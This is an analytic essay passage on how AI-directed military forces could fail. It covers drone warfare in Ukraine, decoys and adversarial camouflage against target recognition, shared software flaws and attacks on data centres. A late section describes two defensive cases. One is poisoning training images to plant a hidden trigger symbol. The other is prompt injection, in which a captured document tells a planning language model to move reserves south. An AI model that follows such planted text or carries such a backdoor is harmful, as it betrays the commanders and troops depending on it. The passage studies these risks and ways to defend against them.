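Russian forces weren't supposed to have Starlink, but they used large numbers of unregistered terminals. Almost all their coordination at the front relied on these, according to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). Russian forces also began fitting terminals to drones. Ukraine couldn't easily do the same over Russia, where Starlink doesn't work, according to a report quoted by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan.

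The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes how Starlink changed Russian drone strikes. In late 2025, Russian units began fitting it to the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam. The Molniya normally has a range of about 30 kilometres, but with Starlink the units could hit moving targets up to 100 kilometres behind the front. In January 2026 they used it against vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad. The larger BM-35 drone, also fitted with Starlink, reached Kyiv.

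Starlink terminals gave Russian drone pilots live control at long range over a link that Ukrainian jammers struggled to break, so the software on board didn't have to choose the targets. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals in Ukraine, but most Ukrainian users had already registered theirs.

RBC-Ukraine's *Russian strikes likely to slow* (2026) reported ISW's forecast that Russia would have to attack supply routes less often, especially near Pokrovsk. By 23 February, ISW judged that the block was already weakening Russia's long-range strikes on Ukrainian supplies. It didn't expect the block to end attacks closer to the front, where Russian units could use other kinds of drone. Russian forces were also extending the range of their glide bombs, building mesh networks and using large drones to carry smaller ones forward.

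Some of the evidence is indirect. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, stopped publishing the locations of its strikes after 4 February, according to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit*. ISW took this as a sign that the Starlink block was hurting the unit's campaign. That is plausible, because publishing strikes closer to the front would have revealed that the drones had lost range, but Rubikon could also have had other reasons for secrecy. The German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung estimates that Russian drone attacks near the front became 20 to 40 per cent less effective. If 100 drones had previously hit 40 targets, they would now hit 24 to 32.

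Estimates of how long Russia will need to replace Starlink differ widely. Beskrestnov said on 9 February that Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. A Ukrainian drone commander expected the search for an alternative to take about six months, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung expected no adequate replacement for three to five years. These estimates may refer to different uses, since a headquarters can use a large dish with a slower connection, while a cheap drone needs a small terminal with a fast one.

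The effect on the ground war is harder to measure. Euromaidan Press reported that Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, but official Ukrainian sources didn't comment. ISW (2026) thought some Ukrainian counterattacks were probably meant to exploit both the loss of Starlink and the recent blocking of Telegram, a messaging app that Russian forces also used to communicate. Their difficulties therefore can't all be attributed to losing Starlink.

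The change lasted beyond February. Russian forces advanced 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 but only 2.9 a day in the same months of 2026, excluding areas they had merely infiltrated. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) says that Russia's loss of Starlink helped Ukraine but wasn't the main cause of the slowdown. Ukrainian forces had been killing Rubikon's pilots since at least August 2025. They had also improved their planning and stepped up attacks on Russian air defences and supply routes. The block seems to have increased an advantage Ukraine already had.

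### What a unit can do when its link fails

Jamming in Ukraine supports part of the case for AI-directed forces, because the more reliably an enemy can cut the links between drones and their operators, the more an army gains by letting the drones make decisions themselves.

But finishing one attack is a small part of fighting a battle. Suppose a unit has ten drones in the air, each with 20 minutes of flight left, when it loses all contact with headquarters for two and a half hours. Terminal guidance may help those ten complete their attacks. For the 130 minutes after that, a person or a machine at the front has to decide whether to launch more, where to send them and which to hold back. One of Molloy's interviewees said full autonomy was mostly limited to returning home after losing contact or flying a preset route.

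Human units also lose communications, but armies have had much longer to prepare for it. Molloy advises commanders to expect broken communications and give subordinates authority in advance, as in mission command. One interviewee described a Ukrainian arrangement in which small sections have their own reconnaissance drones, platoons have drones that drop grenades, and companies have FPV drones. A corporal who finds an enemy gun can attack it without asking permission, so the unit can still find and strike targets if it loses contact with headquarters.

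Mission command can't replace the missing information, though. The corporal may not know that another unit is about to attack the same gun, or that friendly troops have moved into the area. A Ukrainian drone operator told Molloy that coordination with neighbouring units could account for half of a drone's chances of survival, partly because those units might otherwise jam it or shoot it down. Software would have the same problem, because no program can guarantee agreement over links that may fail.

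Planning software running on the machines at the front could in principle keep directing a unit after losing contact with headquarters, as a captain does under mission command. Nothing in the Ukrainian record shows software doing this for a whole unit over several hours. The success of terminal guidance, which steers a single drone during its final approach to a target, is weak evidence that it could.

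An army that kept its planning software on distant servers would be more vulnerable to lost links. When Russian units lost Starlink in February 2026, they went back to older means of communication for several days. Some sources told OSW that this limited the units' activity, but their officers could still give orders by radio or in person. Machines that relied on a server for their plans would have had no such fallback unless engineers had given them a local substitute.

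## Deception, shared flaws and attacks on supporting infrastructure

Onboard software can keep a machine working when its communication links fail, but an enemy can defeat a force without cutting those links. The enemy can fool the software, trigger a fault that every unit shares, corrupt the force from inside, or destroy the computers, power supplies and factories that support it. Human-commanded forces are vulnerable to versions of most of these attacks too, so the comparison depends on which kind of force loses more to each.

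### Decoys and disguises

Armies have long used decoys, and people fall for them. On 26 January 2026, the Russian drone unit Rubikon hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine. Rubikon itself confirmed that the target was a full-scale model, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon drone unit strikes decoy F-16 at Ukrainian airfield*. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* reports that a Ukrainian steel company had delivered 250 mock guns and radars by August 2023.

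Russian troops now seem to be using decoys against software as well. In November 2026 they were parking pickup trucks carrying uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, probably to attract drones that recognise targets by camera. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* adds that there is no reliable data on whether this works. The decoys could save Russia money even if they didn't work often, because the American-made Hornet drones that Ukraine uses on these roads reportedly cost $6,000 each. If a dummy gun truck cost $500, 50 of them would cost $25,000 and could use up $300,000 worth of drones.

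Software can also miss things that no person would. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, describes an example in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). After six days of training a DARPA robot to detect people, eight US Marines tried to reach and touch it without being noticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held fir branches and pretended to be a tree. The robot detected none of them, according to PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023). Business Insider quotes Scharre's explanation that the AI "had been trained to detect humans walking".

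The Marines had spent days around the system, an advantage an enemy might lack, but their tricks required no knowledge of its code. A newer model that can describe any scene in words might well detect a box creeping across a road, though the computer on a cheap drone may not be powerful enough to run one.

Russian forces tried something similar in 2026 by painting trucks with zebra stripes. Image-recognition software learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels such as "truck", and few of its training pictures show striped trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* that the paint may work better than many people realise, although a person can easily recognise a striped truck. He based this on how such software learns rather than on a count of trucks hit.

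Brave1, the Ukrainian technology programme, says a person authorises every strike. If so, the stripes can't make an operator mistake a truck for something else. They can still protect the truck if one operator is watching several drones and looks only at what the software flags.

Decoys and disguises are hard to defend against at the same time. Suppose a road has 100 real trucks, many of them disguised with stripes, and 100 dummies. On a loose setting, the software accepts 90 trucks and 60 dummies as targets, so 40 per cent of the drones hit dummies. On a strict setting, it accepts 50 trucks and ten dummies, which wastes only 17 per cent of the drones but lets half the trucks through. A loose setting also endangers civilians. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses shouldn't label school buses as military too.

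Programming the drone to attack only when its software is confident isn't enough, because the software can be highly confident and wrong. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a study in which image-recognition programs labelled pictures of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence.

The usual response is to retrain the software. Humphreys thinks this would take thousands of images of painted trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. A truck with black-and-white swirls has already appeared. If retraining takes a week and the pattern changes every four weeks, the paint works a quarter of the time. If the pattern changes every week, it works almost all the time. But the Russians have to repaint every truck, while one software update can improve every drone. Engineers can also train the software on invented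 patterns in advance, so it relies more on a truck's shape. In Go, however, a defence against one trick often failed against the next.

### False signals

Spoofing deceives a machine through its receivers instead of its camera. A drone can protect itself by comparing sources. If its satellite receiver puts it four kilometres east of the position indicated by its motion sensors and its view of the ground, it can ignore the satellite signal. An enemy then has to make several different sensors agree on the same false position, which is much harder than fooling one.

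A commander can also ask whether a report makes sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a malfunction. Scharre explains that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm. This alarm was accidental, but the same reasoning can expose a deliberate deception.

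Programmers could have given the warning system a rule about attacks too small to be plausible, if they had thought of it. Even without such a rule, current language models might conclude, as Petrov did, that the alarm was false. It's also unclear how many other officers would have reached that conclusion.

### When identical units fail together

Units that run the same software share its flaws, so one cause can disable them all at once. Scharre argues that this makes autonomous weapons riskier even if each one makes fewer mistakes than a person. A flaw in one machine is probably in all its copies, while thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

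His simplest example is the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when all the computers on eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

Large programs always contain errors. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the software industry, falling to between 0.1 and 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rates, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but a single serious error could be enough for an enemy to exploit.

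Suppose a force has 1,000 units, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a battle. The force loses 50 units on average, and almost always between 30 and 70. Now suppose instead that one shared flaw has a 5 per cent chance of disabling every unit. The average loss is still 50, but the force loses no units in 19 battles out of 20 and all 1,000 units in the other.

Whether independent failures or the shared flaw is worse depends on how many working units the army needs. If it needs 800, independent failures will almost never stop it, while the shared flaw will stop it one time in 20. If it needs 970, independent failures will stop it more than 99 per cent of the time, so the shared flaw is less likely to stop it.

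This calculation treats a shared flaw as a random failure. Although an enemy can't arrange for hundreds of unrelated breakdowns to happen at once, one who has found a shared flaw can keep it secret and exploit it on the day of a major offensive.

Distributed control doesn't remove the danger, because drones that decide for themselves still run the same software. If a painted truck fools one drone, it will probably fool its neighbours, and a vote among them will confirm the mistake. Methods for reaching agreement despite false messages work only while fewer than a third of the swarm's members are faulty, and a shared flaw can affect all of them.

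### What different software costs

The obvious remedy is to run different programs on different units. Suppose four teams each write software for 250 of the 1,000 units, and each program has its own 5 per cent chance of a disabling flaw.

| Force of 1,000 units | Average loss | Chance of losing 250 or more | Chance of losing 500 or more | Chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units fail independently | 50 | almost zero | almost zero | almost zero |
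| One program | 50 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four programs | 50 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 1 in 160,000 |

Using four programs makes losing the whole force extremely unlikely, but it makes losing a quarter of the force almost four times as likely. Four programs therefore suit only an army that can fight on with three-quarters of its units.

They also cost more to write, test and retrain. If the army divides a fixed budget among the four teams, each program may get less testing. If that doubled the chance of a flaw to 10 per cent, the average loss would rise to 100 units, and the chance of losing at least half the force would be 5.2 per cent, slightly higher than with one program. The programs also may not be independent. If all four teams adapt the same free model or train on the same combat footage, their programs may share a blind spot.

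Machines from different makers may also work badly together. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled and another, built by a rival company, ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries a Reuters investigation, quotes a source who blamed this and an earlier accident on software failures and human error. The problems included poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

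More than 500 companies were making FPV drones in Ukraine in 2025, so the country's drones were diverse without anyone planning it. Molloy reports that the industry is now moving towards standard, modular designs to avoid a "zoo of drones". This should simplify supply and repair, but could let one flaw affect more drones. An army could get some of the benefits of both standardisation and diversity by using standard motors, batteries and radios while buying target-recognition software from several teams.

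### Patriots and drone boats

Faults that an army discovers during a war can be deadly, as with the Patriot air-defence system. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software mistook a British Tornado jet for a radar-homing missile. An electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft should have prevented the mistake, but it worked badly, as it had in many exercises. The operator had to approve the shot and did so, and the missile killed the Tornado's crew.

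The army then kept its Patriots on standby so that they wouldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to ready, either not knowing or forgetting that it was in an automatic mode and would fire. The Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

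These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. But nearly all of the 60 batteries in the field harmed no friendly aircraft, even though coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A flaw shared by every unit affects only those exposed to the conditions that trigger it. The eight F-22s failed together because they all crossed the International Date Line.

One failure, which an enemy might cause deliberately, can still disable a whole force indirectly. After a drone fires on its own side, its commander has to decide whether to ground every other drone with the same software, as the army restrained its Patriots.

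The Patriot cases also weaken Scharre's claim about human diversity. An army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", so operators with the same training had something like a shared flaw too. Scharre still prefers to keep people in the loop where possible, because they can stop a failing weapon before it attacks again.

A clearer case of machines failing together occurred in May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats. More than a dozen boats running Lattice, software made by the American company Anduril, rejected their inputs and stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Crews worked overnight and finished towing the boats ashore at nine the next morning, according to an extract of that report in Law in Action's *When Do You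 Know You Are a Clown*.

The boats did no damage by stopping, and in a test that is often the safest response to a fault. In battle it would have left them as stationary targets. An enemy that learned what made them reject their inputs could stop them at will.

Some of these faults may be avoidable. Scharre uses Perrow's theory to argue that some accidents are inevitable. *Machine Failing* (2024) objects that such accounts examine only what armed forces do with software after they receive it. Many important safety decisions come earlier, while governments are buying the software and contractors are writing it.

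### Repairing a whole force at once

Copying software can spread a flaw to many drones, but it can also spread the correction. Engineers need to write only one correction for 1,000 drones with the same faulty program, whereas somebody has to retrain each of 1,000 soldiers who have learned a bad habit, and some of them will forget the new training.

Anduril says it fixed the drone boats' software before testing resumed. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company also found and fixed a fault in the launch system of its Altius drone, which flew successfully two days later. This is Anduril's own account, published in reply to critics, but engineers could plausibly fix a fault within days if they can reproduce it.

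Two days may be too long if the enemy attacks within the hour, and units that have lost their links can't receive the correction. A hurried update can also introduce a new flaw. An army can reduce that danger by updating 50 of its 1,000 units first and waiting to see whether they work. If the update is faulty, the army loses only those 50, but the other 950 keep the old flaw while they wait.

### Tampering, stolen keys and hidden instructions

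An enemy may also try to corrupt the software before a battle. Target-recognition programs learn from labelled pictures. If somebody secretly adds pictures of tanks that carry a certain symbol, labelled as farm vehicles, the program may learn to ignore any tank with that symbol. It could still pass its tests, because the tanks in the test pictures wouldn't have the symbol.

Developers can make it harder to tamper with training pictures by recording where each one came from and having the people who collect and label them sign their work digitally. They can also test the program on pictures kept out of training. But the enemy could stage misleading scenes for the army's drones to film, and the signatures on that footage would be genuine. Retraining the software quickly to keep up with camouflage also leaves less time for checks.

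Stolen credentials are a more direct danger, because they could let an enemy give orders to the whole force. Requiring several approvals for major orders limits the damage. Engineers can also give each drone its own key, so that capturing one doesn't let the enemy impersonate the rest. Keys that expire after a day are of little use to a thief, but they would also disable a drone that had been out of contact for two days.

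A force that plans with a language model has another weakness, because the model receives both orders and information as text. If it reads a captured enemy document containing a sentence that tells any AI to move its reserves south, it may follow that sentence as an order instead of treating it as something the enemy wrote.

People are usually better protected against this trick. In 1943 British intelligence left a body carrying false letters where it would wash ashore in Spain. The letters helped persuade the Germans that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia instead of Sicily, but no German general would have obeyed an order in a British letter.

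Authentication helps by marking which messages are orders. A separate, simpler program can then block any action that the signed orders don't allow, whatever the language model recommends. Hidden instructions could still lead the model to choose badly among permitted actions. For example, if its orders let it place the reserves anywhere in the sector, the program wouldn't stop it from following a hidden instruction to move them south.

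There is no combat record of such attacks on an AI-directed force, but related systems have had security flaws. In 2015 two researchers revealed that they could remotely control the steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Chomsky reports that early reviews of NGC2, a command system Anduril is helping to build, found vulnerabilities in its testing environment, and that developers corrected them within weeks.

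### Strikes on data centres

Until 2026, defeating military software by bombing the computers it runs on was largely theoretical. On 1 March that year, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Drones hit two directly in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged the third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

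The strikes may have had a military purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including the AI model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence tasks. Iran's Fars news agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres supported enemy military activity. Nobody outside the company and the military knows whether the strikes interrupted any military computing. The American campaign against Iran continued, which suggests that the strikes didn't paralyse it, but humans commanded that campaign, and it had computers in many other places.

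Cloud companies spread each region's work over separate sites, called availability zones, so that one accident won't stop everything. If each of three zones had an independent 1 per cent chance of being out of action on a given day, two or more would be out together about once in 3,400 days. Iran knocked out two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates on one day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. An enemy can attack the backups too, so they may protect poorly against attack even if they work well against accidents.

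Data centres are also large and hard to hide. Kahn notes that their cooling units and generators often stand outside, so an attacker can shut down a data centre without hitting the computers. Repairs are slow. On 30 April Amazon said recovery in the Emirates would take several more months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still disrupted.

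But destroying a computer doesn't destroy copies of its software stored elsewhere. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions and restore what they couldn't reach from remote backups, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). A military with spare computers on another continent could do this in hours or days if it had prepared, whereas an army can't restore a general who has been killed.

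But moving the work away makes the force depend on longer links. Seventeen undersea cables in the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and in March 2026 they ran through a war zone.

### Food, fuel, chips and factories

A human army's most basic needs are simpler than an AI force's. Soldiers need food every day, but they can ration it, and most armies can buy or take it in any country they fight in, whereas very few countries can make advanced chips. Recruits are harder to replace than factories, though, because a country can rebuild a factory in a year or two but needs about 20 years to raise new recruits.

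AI-directed and human-commanded forces both need fuel. Ukraine has been attacking Russian refineries, pipelines and fuel depots, and any resulting shortage would affect trucks whether a human or an AI commanded them. An army in which software directs human soldiers would carry the heaviest burden, because it would need food and recruits as well as computers.

Factories for small drones are fairly easy to disperse. By Molloy's figures, Ukraine's 500 or more companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, or about 375,000 a month, while its forces used a little over 200,000 a month. If the companies were all the same size, Russia would have to put nearly half of them out of action before production fell below what Ukraine's forces use.

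Spreading production across many factories protects Ukraine less if they all rely on the same parts. If every company needs a motor from one Chinese supplier, an export ban could stop production at all of them. Ukrainian manufacturers have therefore been replacing Chinese parts with their own. An army can also stockpile chips, which take up little space and keep for years, though old chips may be too slow for new software.

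### How far onboard computing helps

A drone that carries its own computer can keep flying and recognising targets after the enemy destroys every data centre. But an expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* wants an operator to guide the drone to the right area first, because a navigation error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Commanding a force takes more computing than recognising a truck, but it doesn't necessarily require a data centre. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Vector said that his side coordinates thousands of drones from laptops in many places, which makes its command harder to bomb, according to Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*. People make the decisions there, and no one has independently confirmed the numbers. An AI commander might run on larger computers in a few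 dozen vehicles. An enemy could destroy these vehicles but would have to find them first.

Training the software takes far more computing than running it, which makes training harder to disperse. An army might run its programs on drones and still need large, fixed sites to train them. Losing those sites wouldn't affect an attack that night, but if the enemy repainted its trucks the following week, the army couldn't retrain its drones to recognize them unless it had moved the work abroad or kept enough computers in reserve. A few machines in a basement might be enough to retrain a small recognition program. A large planning model might need thousands of chips, and the army would have to keep using the old version until it found them.
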